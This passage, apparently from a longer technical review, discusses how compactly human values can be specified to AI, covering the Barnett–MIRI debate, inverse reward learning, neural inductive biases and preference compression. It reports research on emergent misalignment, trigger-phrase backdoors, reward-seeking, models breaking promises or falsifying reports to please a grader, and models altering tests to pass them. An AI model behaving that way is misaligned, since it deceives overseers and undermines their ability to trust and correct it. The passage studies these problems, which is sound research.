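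Adapters of this kind for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model contain about 40 million numbers. At 0.41 bits each, they take up roughly 2 megabytes, about 80,000 times the 26 bytes of Morris and colleagues. Much of the difference is probably because David and colleagues measure how well the model predicts the full text of solutions it hasn't seen, while Morris and colleagues count only correct final answers. Similarly, reproducing everything people write about what is good could take far more bits than choosing good outcomes, if both led to the same verdicts.

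Another of their experiments gives a reason not to read too much into a good score. They trained models on maths questions, each followed by the reasoning for a different question and then the correct answer. This cut Qwen2.5-7B's score from 77.6% to 23.7%, but heavily compressing the resulting adapter raised the score to 82.9%, higher than before the training. Most of the recovery came from shrinking the changes to the weights. A small change in a partly wrong direction can help a model that can already do most of the task, so the high score is mainly evidence of what the model could do before the training.

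### Barnett's argument

In 2023 Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI forecasting, started a dispute about what such knowledge means for human values. He was responding to the views of Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, all of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

In a 2007 parable by Yudkowsky, someone asks a wishing machine to move their mother further from the centre of a burning building, and it throws her out of the building. The wish didn't mention that they also wanted her alive and healthy. Yudkowsky commented that some finite message would describe all the judgments a person would make, but it wouldn't be short. In a 2017 talk, Soares used an example from Disney's *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse tells a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Barnett takes these stories to be about the *value identification problem*, the problem of specifying a function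 that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones well enough to be safe to optimise.

GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, could already identify throwing someone's mother out of a building as a bad way to rescue her. It answered most ethical questions sensibly and usually did what people meant. Barnett argued that this was substantial progress on value identification and that future models would soon evaluate outcomes about as reliably as an ordinary person. Anyone could then use such a model as the value function by describing an outcome to it and taking its answer as the outcome's value. The goal could be stated briefly as "maximise what this function returns", however complex the function is.

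Barnett said that MIRI had never predicted that AI would fail to understand human values. Barnett's point was that people could get the judgments out of GPT-4. Understanding alone doesn't provide a usable function, because an AI that understood values perfectly could lie about them or refuse to answer. Barnett also thought it unreasonable to demand judgment much better than an ordinary person's, since the parable is about the judgments the wisher would make.

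### Understanding values and caring about them

Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He thinks the complexity of values matters because it has to go into an AI's preferences, which is much harder than getting it into the AI's predictions. In 2024 he added that even a perfect black box for judging outcomes wouldn't reduce the complexity of what has to end up inside the AI. He also objected that nobody can connect a judging function to an AI directly, because the function has to exist as something physical. If it is a person pressing a button, the AI may get a higher score by drugging the person or seizing the button. Barnett answered that judging a proposal is generally easier than coming up with it, and that people could use other AI tools to keep the supervision reliable.

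Bensinger explained why preferences should be harder to train into an AI than beliefs. An AI with false beliefs about chemistry will fail at chemistry, so training for competence corrects them. An AI that secretly wants to calculate digits of π may do just as well in training as one with the intended goal, provided it realises that good behaviour serves its purpose. Others pointed out that developers can penalise bad behaviour as well as bad predictions, but the AI in Bensinger's example behaves well, so they would have no bad behaviour to penalise.

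If Bensinger is right, the difficulty doesn't depend much on description length. One commenter on the 2007 parable argued that training tends to produce simple goals unless someone steers it skilfully, so an AI is unlikely to end up with goals as complex as ours. Another replied that the same conclusion would follow even if our values were fairly simple. A particular goal of only 100 bits would still have about a 1 in $2^{100}$ chance of arising by luck. Success depends on whether developers can steer training towards a chosen goal, and the problem in Bensinger's example of the digits of π is just as serious for a simple goal.

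Barnett had some textual support from Arbital, which says complexity of value makes it hard to build AIs that do the right thing because "niceness requires a lot of work to specify". Language models have greatly reduced that work for everyday judgments. However, Soares's replies show that this did little to change MIRI's overall view. He estimated that choosing what to optimise for was less than a fifth of the alignment problem, and he thought answering ethical dilemmas well was not the hard part of even that choice.

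### Two meanings of "human values"

Steven Byrnes, who earlier estimated the length of the brain's innate rewards, thought that the two sides meant different things by "human values". Barnett and most of the commenters meant stated values, which people report when asked, while MIRI meant idealised values, the result of what Yudkowsky calls *coherent extrapolated volition*. Byrnes said that GPT-4 could supply the stated values, but so could a random person. Idealised values would require new moral concepts and arguments, which he thought would be as hard for an AI to produce as new science. He also doubted that the idealised notion was coherent.

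Barnett accepted much of this but pointed out that MIRI had been interested in more than idealised values. Yudkowsky had recommended starting with AIs that carry out limited tasks, such as curing a disease without harmful side effects, and Arbital treated even those tasks as difficult to specify. An AI carrying out a limited task needs to know what ordinary people would count as a harmful side effect. This seems right, and language models have helped most here.

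### A short pointer to a learned concept

One participant summarised Barnett's idea as a piece of code that calls GPT and asks it what's good. Such code needs very few bits. A critic answered that an instruction to dial a random phone number and ask whoever picks up is also short, since a ten-digit number takes only about 33 bits. Yudkowsky had long accepted that values might have a short description for a reader with access to humans. Defenders of the idea replied that the person on the phone would be too slow and would lack the context, whereas a model could judge each step as the AI planned it. Both points are fair. Language models mainly reduced the running time. A description that relies on asking people is short but too slow to evaluate millions of plans a second, while a model with roughly the same judgments comes much closer to that speed.

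Pointing to a concept inside a model also takes few bits. If a model has a million concepts, about 20 bits can pick out any of them. The concept of a good outcome has close neighbours, including what people say is good, what they approve of when shown it, what they choose, and what they think they want. Choosing among eight neighbours takes three more bits, but it is hard to find out which three bits are right because these concepts match in nearly every ordinary case.

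Soares recalls an example from Yudkowsky of how this can go wrong. Suppose an AI is testing whether its goal is what humans value or what they give a thumbs-up to. It can construct an outcome that looks good to people but isn't, and see how they respond. They give it a thumbs-up because it looks good, and the AI concludes that its goal is to get thumbs-ups.

Asking a model "Is this outcome good?" raises the same problem. A pretrained model predicts how someone would answer the question in writing. After post-training, the answer also reflects what the developers and their labellers rewarded. Either answer is likely to be right about the mother in the burning building. But if an outcome is bad in a way that almost nobody would notice, both answers will probably be wrong, even if the model has the information it needs to work out why the outcome is bad.

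A model may also lack the concept people want to point to. Soares compares this to monkeys, which are fairly good at spreading their genes and will even make sacrifices for close relatives, but have no concept of genetic fitness that anyone could turn into their goal. A model might likewise give good moral answers through many separate intuitions, without having the concept. The phrase "what people would want if they knew more" is short, but to find the answer a model would have to reproduce people's reflection, rather than look up a fact like the capital of France. Soares thinks small flaws in the model's picture of how humans reflect could lead to very different results, so he would rather point an AI at careful humans than at a model of them.

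A direction in a model's internal activity could also serve as the pointer, but only because the rest of the model already represents goodness. In the discussion under *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, the commenter who had offered such directions as evidence that values are simple accepted this and suggested that the concept's length lies in the weights the direction activates. Nobody in the discussion knew how many weights were involved. The commenter also expects the known direction to be only the most general of several, with perhaps fewer than ten accounting for most of the variation in people's judgments of how good actions are. If so, a pointer to the general direction would miss whatever the others represent.

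Soares granted that values could be complex for an ordinary computer but simple for a model trained extensively on writing about people. In that case, he said, he would conclude that values were complex and that "this turned out not to be a great obstacle to alignment", though he didn't expect that to happen. In the notation used here, K(V) would be large and K(V|θ) small.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

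A language model's success with everyday requests is evidence that it understands what people mean by them, but it doesn't show that the model can identify preferences that people themselves would struggle to express. Some optimists nevertheless regarded the question of conveying values to machines as settled by 2026. *Alignment is proven tractable* (2026) says that people can now convey to a computer both what their words mean and what they actually prefer, which they couldn't do ten years ago. The change is large. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun were still debating in 2019 whether AI could ever understand human values. Leading systems of that period, such as the Go program AlphaGo Zero, learned by playing against themselves, which taught them nothing about people.

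Barnett's more recent argument is about what AIs will want. In the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AIs trained by anything like current methods will have preferences very different from ours. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the book offers little evidence for this.

Yudkowsky and Soares reject the idea that someone has to list every human value. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the book's online supplement, they say that giving an AI all our values is no harder than giving it a goal that "points at" humanity and at what humans are trying to do. With such a goal, developers would not have to get every preference and trade-off right by hand, and the goal could allow for moral progress. They still think that giving an AI this goal is far beyond current training methods.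 Developers would have to get the AI to pursue the right notions of "humanity" and "trying to do", and to accept correction when they discovered a mistake.

The supplement gives examples of how a short pointer could go wrong. An AI that wanted "free people getting what they want" might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s forever, or count all animals as people and design an ideal world for nematodes, the most numerous animals. If the phrase left 30 independent yes/no questions like these open, the answers would take only 30 bits, but they would distinguish about a billion possible readings, and perhaps only a few of those would be good.

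A language model can supply many of those 30 bits. It has learned that "people" in "free people" doesn't include nematodes, and that someone who wants their mother out of a burning building wants her alive. It helps less with whether people should get what they want now or what they would want after thousands of years of moral change. People disagree about that and most have never considered it, so their writing may contain no settled answer for a model to learn.

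## Why the shortest hypothesis that fits may be the wrong one

More data usually brings an MDL learner closer to the truth. But some wrong hypotheses about human values are short and fit everything a person could ever do, so more data can't rule them out. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed that a learner always faces such hypotheses when it infers what people want from their behaviour alone.

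### Five explanations of one person

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person with three functions. The *policy* π gives the person's action in each situation. The *reward* R scores how much the person wants each action in each situation, from −1 to 1. The *planner* p turns a reward into a policy, so it contains all of the person's skill, forgetfulness and bias. A pair (p, R) explains the person's behaviour if p(R) = π. The learner is looking for R but can only observe π. To make the learner's task as easy as possible, they assume it already knows π completely, including what the person would do in situations that never arise.

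Suppose that Ana wants to get to work on time. She sets an alarm for six, presses snooze twice and has to run for the bus. The natural explanation is that she values being on time and gives too much weight to comfort in the moment. At least four other pairs predict exactly the same behaviour:

| | Planner | Reward | What it implies about Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect planner | picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever Ana does, 0 for anything else | She wants to press snooze twice and run for the bus |
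| Indifferent planner | produces Ana's behaviour whatever the reward is | always 0 | She wants nothing |
| Contrary planner | picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever Ana does, 0 for anything else | She hates everything she does and always does it |
| Mirror image | the true planner, altered to reverse the sign of any reward it receives | the true reward with its sign reversed | She wants to be late and is bad at it |

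An AI that acted on the mirror-image hypothesis would try to make Ana late. An AI that took her to be a perfect planner would conclude that she never makes mistakes, even when she is manipulated, so if a deceptive advert led her to buy something, the AI would infer that she wanted to buy it.

Every possible reward fits, because an indifferent planner, which acts the same whatever the reward, can be paired with any of them. Tom Everitt and colleagues had already shown that whatever an AI then does, at least one of these rewards would make its loss at least half the maximum possible.

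### Why the false explanations are so short

Learners usually escape results of this kind by preferring simple hypotheses, but that doesn't help here. Take the shortest program for Ana's policy. The perfect planner's reward needs only one more line of Python, `def reward(s, a): return a == policy(s)`, which is 39 characters or 312 bits. Picking the highest reward takes a short loop. The indifferent planner is even simpler, since it runs the policy and ignores the reward. For each of these false pairs,

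$$K(p_{\text{false}}, R_{\text{false}}) \le K(\pi) + c_1.$$

Any pair that explains Ana's behaviour also yields her policy, because a program can run the planner on the reward. So for every such pair, including the true one,

$$K(\pi) \le K(p, R) + c_2.$$

Together, these mean that the perfect, indifferent and contrary planners are each at most a constant longer than any other explanation of Ana, true or false. The constant is small in any language that can express these operations briefly. As before, somebody could invent a language in which the true pair is a single symbol, but that language would already contain the answer.

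The mirror image needs a separate argument because it contains the true planner and the true reward, with two minus signs added. A short program can add or remove those signs, so the two pairs differ in length by only a few bits. Even a small difference matters under a simplicity prior, which makes a hypothesis 1,024 times as likely if it is ten bits shorter. But there is no general reason to expect the true pair to be the shorter one, since "pick the highest" and "pick the lowest" are equally short instructions.

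Counting running time as well as length doesn't help either. The indifferent planner runs about as fast as the policy itself. The perfect planner seems slower, since it has to run the policy once for each possible action, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that a small shortcut removes the extra work. They also consider penalising only a complex planner or only a complex reward. Each penalty still allows a false pair, because one pair has a reward of zero and the others have trivial planners. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but a learner could then combine them, using the indifferent planner in some situations and the perfect planner in the rest.

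The argument so far shows only that the true pair isn't much shorter than the false ones. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is much longer, because it has to describe human biases precisely. In one experiment they cite, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. The true pair would have to include the correct size of every such effect.

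However, Ana's policy already contains the effects of her biases, since it covers everything she does. What it lacks is any indication of which actions are mistakes. Up to a small error term,

$$K(p, R) \approx K(\pi) + K(p, R \mid \pi),$$

so the true pair is longer by the number of bits it takes to separate wants from mistakes for a reader who already knows all of her behaviour. If that takes 100 bits, a simplicity prior makes each false pair about $2^{100}$ times as likely as the true one. More observations can't change these odds, because all the pairs predict them equally well.

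Armstrong and Mindermann think the number is large because people judge rationality differently. Americans and Indians have given systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In a study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, participants disagreed about which gambles were rational to choose, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. People have also thought about rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple method for inferring what someone wants from their behaviour.

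This evidence is suggestive, but disagreement also helps the learner a little. If a billion different pairs were all reasonable, the learner would need to find only one of them, which takes about 30 fewer bits than finding a particular one. Failed attempts are also weak evidence of a large number, because they would be unsurprising even if the missing information were short but nobody had thought of the right way to put it.

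### What a learner needs besides behaviour

A learner also needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about the planner or the reward that it can't derive from observations. Value learning has always used them. Abbeel and Ng assume that the expert their learner observes is maximising a reward, which is reasonable for a skilled driver. A weaker assumption is that people make random errors but choose better actions more often. This fails for Ana because she presses snooze every morning, so her errors aren't random.

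Better assumptions might be that an action people regret is usually a mistake, or that irrelevant numbers shouldn't affect what something is worth to a person. Like the clause about consciousness, these lengthen the hypothesis without removing any exceptions, so a learner that follows MDL will never adopt them by itself. But people can write them in, and the same assumptions would work for everyone. If they took 1,000 bytes, that would be a tiny addition for interpreting the behaviour of eight billion people.

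Somebody could ask Ana what she wants, but her answer is also an action, so the policy includes it. Under the perfect-planner hypothesis, her saying "I wish I'd got up at six" shows only that she wanted to say it. Her statement becomes evidence about punctuality once the learner assumes that people are usually sincere and right about what they want. That assumption takes one sentence to state, and it rules out all the false pairs in the table, at least for people who sometimes say what they want. It still leaves errors because, as Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, the rewards people specify often mix their goals with their beliefs about how to achieve them. For example, Ana may say that she wants an earlier alarm when her goal is to arrive on time.

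Brain data would show the learner how Ana produces her behaviour, which the theorem leaves out. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat it only if he holds the last two tens. She calls, perhaps because she wants money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. She might instead want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and be convinced by his confident play that he has the tens. The two rewards are exact negatives of each other, but the action is the same. A learner that knew her algorithm could tell the cases apart. In the first, she estimates her chances of winning from the cards and calls if they are above 50%. In the second, she estimates them from Bob's manner and calls if they are below 50%.

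This works only if we know that one variable in the algorithm stands for Alice's chance of winning, and the variables in a brain aren't labelled. A learner could also describe every neuron correctly and still conclude that Alice wants nothing, because it is possible to describe a mechanism completely without identifying any part of it as a want. Brain data therefore can't replace normative assumptions, though it might allow shorter ones, such as the assumption that a certain circuit represents what a person wants.

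The third possibility is a shared prior. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. A language model can learn many of these assumptions from text, since people write a great deal about regret, temptation and bad decisions. Given the model's weights θ, the description length K(p, R | π, θ) might be quite small. The theorem isn't worrying in that case, because the weights are in effect a language with human judgments built in. A program still has to locate the right judgments in the model, as it would any learned concept.

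The theorem is therefore a strong argument against inferring values from behaviour and program length alone. But nearly all proposals for value learning also use statements, labels or a model trained on human writing, so the theorem is only a weak argument against value learning in general.

### What neural networks favour

No real system tries programs in order of length. Training a neural network means adjusting its weights until it fits the data, so the hypothesis it ends up with depends on which functions are easy to reach this way.

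There is good evidence that these functions tend to be simple. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2019), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied a small network with seven yes/no inputs and one yes/no output. Such a network has 128 possible inputs, so there are $2^{128}$ functions that it might compute. They chose its weights at random ten billion times. If all functions had been equally likely, hardly any would have come up twice. Instead, some came up very often, and these were simple by a measure based on file compression. The probability of a function f stayed below a bound of the form

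$$P(f) \le 2^{-a\tilde{K}(f) + b},$$

where $\tilde{K}$ is the measured complexity and a and b are constants.

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost* (2021), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues found that, among the functions that fit the data, the ones training finds most often are mostly the ones that random weights would produce most often. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Mingard and colleagues weakened a network's preference for simple functions by changing how they set its initial weights, and the network then generalised much worse.

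*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) reports similar results for larger systems. It found that networks designed for images could compress data from unrelated fields, and that language models are biased towards simple sequences even before training. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls this a *soft* inductive bias. The network can represent an enormous range of functions, but among those that fit the data, it tends to learn simpler ones. This is why a network with billions of weights can learn from far fewer examples than a count of its possible functions would suggest.

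Simple for a network isn't the same as short for a programmer, though. A network's preferences define a code of their own, in which a function that training finds with probability P(f) takes log₂(1/P(f)) bits. A program that contained a description of the network and its training could use this code, so

$$K(f) \le \log_2\frac{1}{P(f)} + c,$$

where c is the length of that description. The inequality runs only one way. Anything a network learns easily has a fairly short description for a reader who has the network, but a function with a short description may still be very hard for the network to learn.

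Some functions are easy to describe but hard for a neural network to learn. *Parity*, for example, returns yes if an odd number of its inputs are yes. A program for it takes one line, but changing any single input reverses the answer. Hahn and Rofin (2024) proved in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* that transformers, the networks behind language models, can compute such functions on long inputs only with very precisely set weights, which training rarely finds. Some moral considerations also reverse a verdict by themselves. Consent, for instance, makes the difference between surgery and assault. Language models handle that case well, presumably because people have written so much about it, but a network with little relevant training might treat a less familiar exception like the ordinary cases it resembles.

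Networks can also learn a different pattern from the one people intend. Geirhos and colleagues (2019) made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People classified them by shape about 96% of the time, while a standard image network did so only about 22% of the time. Either shape or texture would have worked for classifying ordinary photographs. In another case, an agent learned to play a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right.

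Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a pattern in such errors by training agents on over 100 different sequences of tasks and testing them in more than 250 environments unlike those in training. The goals the agents pursued in these new environments depended heavily on which features were salient. Salience depends on the agent's senses and its earlier training, so one can't infer it from the length of a program.

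### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Language models provide a more direct test of which values a network learns easily. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes insecure code without warning the user. When asked selected questions on unrelated subjects, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

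When the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the effect disappeared. So the model seems to have learned something closer to "be the kind of assistant that would do this to a user" than a link between insecure code and hostile opinions.

The examples also fit a much narrower lesson, which was to write insecure code and otherwise behave as before. People usually draw the narrower lesson in such cases, as the size principle predicts. But the principle doesn't favor the narrower lesson here, because this kind of training, like the two-part code, takes the questions as given and teaches a model only to predict the answers. The broad rule and the narrow one both predict insecure code, so which one the model learns depends on its inductive bias.

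Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) tested that bias in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*. When they trained models on bad medical advice, the models became broadly misaligned. To get a model that gave bad advice only about medicine, they had to add a penalty for changing its behaviour on other subjects. The broad solution fitted the training data better than the narrow one and was more robust to random changes to the weights. It also had more effect on the model's predictions of ordinary text, which suggests that pretraining had already made the underlying concept important.

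We would expect this from conditional description length. If a pretrained model already represents malicious characters, "act like one" is a short instruction. "Act like one, but only about medicine" needs an extra clause that doesn't improve the fit to the training data. A network will learn such a clause if it is needed to fit the data. When Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only after a certain trigger phrase, it was misaligned only when the phrase was present.

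The effect also occurs with harmless behaviour. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues trained a model to use outdated names for birds, and it began to answer unrelated questions as though it were living in the 19th century. Generalizing this broadly helps value learning when the labels are good, but it is dangerous when they have a consistent flaw, because a model may learn the sort of character who would have that flaw.

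### Predicting what the rater will approve

Because people supply the labels, every hypothesis about what is good has a rival, which is that the labels track what the rater will approve. A model might learn to predict either one. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, published the best-known analysis of this problem, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021).

In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and its owners watch through a camera. Part of the AI, the *predictor*, has learned to predict what the camera will show. If a thief put a picture of the diamond in front of the lens, the predictor might well represent the fact that the diamond was gone, but the owners would see nothing wrong. They therefore train a second part, the *reporter*, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They label its answers in cases where they know the truth.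 Two reporters would do equally well:

- A **direct translator** finds the predictor's own information about the diamond and puts it into words.
- A **human simulator** works out what the owners would believe after watching the camera, and gives that as its answer.

Both are right whenever the owners are. They differ only when something has fooled the owners, and the owners can't label those cases correctly.

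Christiano and colleagues worry that the human simulator may be simpler than the direct translator. The simulator needs a model of how people reach conclusions, and that model stays the same length however sophisticated the predictor becomes. The direct translator has to connect human concepts such as "diamond" to the predictor's representation of the world. If a more advanced predictor represents the world very differently, that connection could take many more bits to specify. They also considered favouring faster reporters, since simulating a person's reasoning takes computing time, but found ways this could fail too.

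Mistaken labels make the problem worse, because they can give the human simulator the shorter total in a two-part code even when the direct translator is the simpler reporter. Suppose that the translator is simpler by 1,000 bits, but that the owners were fooled in 1% of the labelled cases and the simulator predicts all of these mistakes. With 10,000 labels, listing the translator's 100 exceptions takes about 817 bits, so its total is still shorter. With 100,000 labels, listing its 1,000 exceptions takes about 8,090 bits, so the simulator's total is much shorter. The two totals are equal at around 12,000 labels. More data usually favours a rule that is closer to the truth, but here it favours the rule that reproduces the owners' mistakes.

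### Tests for reward-seeking

Reinforcement learning creates the same ambiguity. A *grader*, usually automatic, scores a model's attempts at a task. The model could learn to do the task as its developers intended, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward, which researchers call *reward-seeking*. Both lead to the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended.

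Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separate them by changing what a model believes. They train one copy of the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts, according to which OpenAI's grader prefers, say, double quotation marks in code, while the company's leadership prefers single ones. For a second copy, they swap the two preferences. Neither set of documents describes what AI models do, so the copies can't simply imitate an example. Both copies then write code. If q is the proportion of solutions with double quotation marks, the measure is

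$$\Delta = \text{logit}(q_{\text{grader prefers double}}) - \text{logit}(q_{\text{grader prefers single}}), \qquad \text{logit}(q) = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

A positive Δ means the model follows the grader over the leadership. The documents have to cover both sides, because a model that learned only about the grader might assume everybody else wanted the same thing.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, since the original model already leaned towards the grader.

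They then applied the method to four stages of the reinforcement learning that produced OpenAI's o3, using a version of the run without safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly favoured the grader over the users, the leadership and an invented EU law. Its preferences among the other three changed little. The shift towards the grader was clear on some sets, but weaker and less consistent on others.

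They also tested a more important choice than punctuation. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish the task only by breaking that promise.

| | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards honesty | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stage of training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late stage of training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

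The 87% is slightly below the late model's rate before it saw any documents, so the belief that graders reward honesty changed its behaviour most. The model understood honesty well enough to practise it, but whether it did depended on what it thought would score well. The pattern was similar in a test where the model had to decide whether to falsify reports.

Training that rewards cheating has a larger effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks that they could pass by altering the tests. This training raised gpt-oss-120b's average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points. The shift in Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, rose only from 2 to 15 points, which fits Redwood's impression that this model had learned the cheating less thoroughly.

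The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly short tasks, and the method took a lot of adjustment before it worked reliably. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect by comparing Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find it. Olmo 3 may not be a reward-seeker, but Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result on a new model could also mean that the documents hadn't changed its beliefs in the right way. The failed replication therefore doesn't refute their findings on o3, but it does count against assuming that any amount of reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking.

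Description length suggests why the amount and variety of training might matter. Suppose that a habit that scores well in one training environment takes 20 bits to describe, while the general rule "work out what the grader rewards here and do that" takes 2,000. The general rule is then shorter than a separate habit for each environment once there are more than 100 environments. The blog post *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model of training, in which enough variety makes reward-seeking dominant by the end even if it is very unlikely at the start. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues set out a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tested it on several training set-ups. They argue that developers need to identify the pressures behind misaligned traits to address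 the root cause.

### When the intended hypothesis is the simpler one

"Do what the user wants" also works across many environments, so variety favours it over separate habits for the same reason. The more often graders reward something users don't want, the further its score falls below that of reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of several simple motivations that would get the best possible score in training, and notes that an aligned motivation can come close. *Inoculation prompting* can narrow the gap. Developers tell the model during training that exploiting a flawed test is acceptable, so a model that cheats is following instructions, and the cheating no longer favours a motive that conflicts with them.

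There is also a general argument that the intended hypothesis should be shorter. Let H be the function that returns what raters approve. Raters mostly approve of things because they are good, so the natural way to describe H is to describe V and then list the raters' errors. If no shorter route to H exists, then

$$K(H \mid \theta) \approx K(V \mid \theta) + K(H \mid V, \theta),$$

and predicting the raters always takes more bits than predicting what is good. This is plausible for everyday moral questions, which people judge by thinking about the people affected. It is much less plausible for the vault, where the owners' approval has a short description of its own: the diamond appears on the camera. The argument is therefore weakest where people judge by appearances because they can't check the facts, and an advanced AI would produce many such cases.

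Pretraining should help too, since people write far more about helping one another than about satisfying automatic graders. The measurements above are consistent with this. Kimi K2.5 hardly favoured the grader before Redwood's training, and on the promise test the early version of o3 favoured it much less than the late version did. The unmodified gpt-oss-120b already favoured it by 33 points, but OpenAI had trained that model with reinforcement learning before releasing it.

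If broad solutions are easier to learn, good behaviour should also generalise from a narrow set of examples. OpenAI researchers reported in 2026 that reinforcement learning on traits such as truthfulness, in realistic situations, improved models on a wide range of alignment tests. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) replicated the main results on a smaller open model, GPT-OSS-20B. After training, that model was also harder to corrupt by asking it to play a bad character. The paper's results on other models were much weaker, perhaps because its training data were not good enough or because newer models had less room to improve.

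## How far human preference judgments can be compressed

A few thousand bits are enough to specify a maths task to a pretrained language model, and several research groups have tried something similar with human preferences. They usually start with a set of preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two answers and a label recording which answer somebody chose. Some researchers compress the labels into a few sentences and others into a few numbers. In both cases a language model reads the compressed version, so the results concern K(V|θ), the description length of values given the model, rather than K(V).

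### Compression into words

In *constitutional AI*, a training method from Anthropic, a language model judges answers by a written list of principles called a constitution. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, run this backwards. They start with the labels and look for the constitution c that maximises

$$\text{agreement}\bigl(p_o,\ p_M(c)\bigr) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |c| \le n,$$

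where $p_o$ are the original labels, $p_M(c)$ are the choices a model M makes when it follows c, and n is the number of principles allowed.

A language model takes one labelled pair at a time and proposes rules of at most ten words that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". A second model groups similar rules, and the method keeps one from each group. The language model then applies each remaining rule to all the pairs. The five rules with the most correct choices relative to incorrect ones become the constitution.

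Compressing preferences into a constitution works well when the preferences are invented. Findeis and colleagues made 30 preference pairs from three rules: prefer cats to dogs, green to blue, and lemon ice cream to raspberry. GPT-3.5-Turbo's choices matched 38% of the labels without a constitution and 87% with a constitution. The match was 52% when the constitution had one principle and 90% when it had ten.

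Real human choices are harder to compress. In AlpacaEval, a standard data set, four people judged each pair of responses, and the majority decided the label. Findeis and colleagues extracted constitutions from 65 pairs and tested them on 65 others. They repeated the experiment with every label reversed to see whether a constitution could override what the model had already learned about what people prefer.

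| Labels | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with a constitution | GPT-4o's own choices, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people chose | 72.6% | 68.5% | 28.0% |
| The opposite | 26.9% | 66.4% | 72.3% |

On the real labels, the constitution lowers agreement by four points. GPT-4o's weights already contain a better description of these preferences than five short sentences can give, and Findeis and colleagues suspect that the sentences draw the model away from it. With the reversed labels, the constitution helps a lot, but reversing each of GPT-4o's choices works even better and takes one bit to specify.

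A two-part code gives a rough measure of this compression. A rule that gets 66.4% of labels right still leaves about 0.92 bits per label for the exceptions, so it saves 0.08 of the one bit a raw label takes. At ten bits a word, a constitution of five ten-word principles takes around 500 bits. Compared with sending the reversed labels raw, it would save bits overall only after more than 6,000 of them. On the real labels it never would, because GPT-4o predicts them better without it. Part of the trouble is that no principle could predict all the labels, since the label is random when the four judges split evenly.

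The constitutions are more useful for showing people what is in the data. In Chatbot Arena, where volunteers compare chatbots, a rule favouring answers that are "overly lengthy" applies to 97% of pairs and matches the label in 57% of those. In AlpacaEval, a rule favouring numbered lists applies to only 12% of pairs but matches the label in 73% of those. A short description of the labels may therefore partly describe the raters' weaknesses. It may also not reflect the raters' own reasoning, since quite different constitutions can fit the same labels equally well.

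Constitutions also differ between groups of people. Findeis and colleagues studied two groups born in different regions whose preferences were known to differ from the average. A constitution extracted from the first group's labels matched 77% of them but only 38% of the second group's. The first group seemed to like concise answers, while the second often wanted more detail. The contrast is probably exaggerated, because the researchers selected pairs of answers on which each group was unusual and tested each constitution on the pairs it came from.

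### Seventy pairs and sixty criteria

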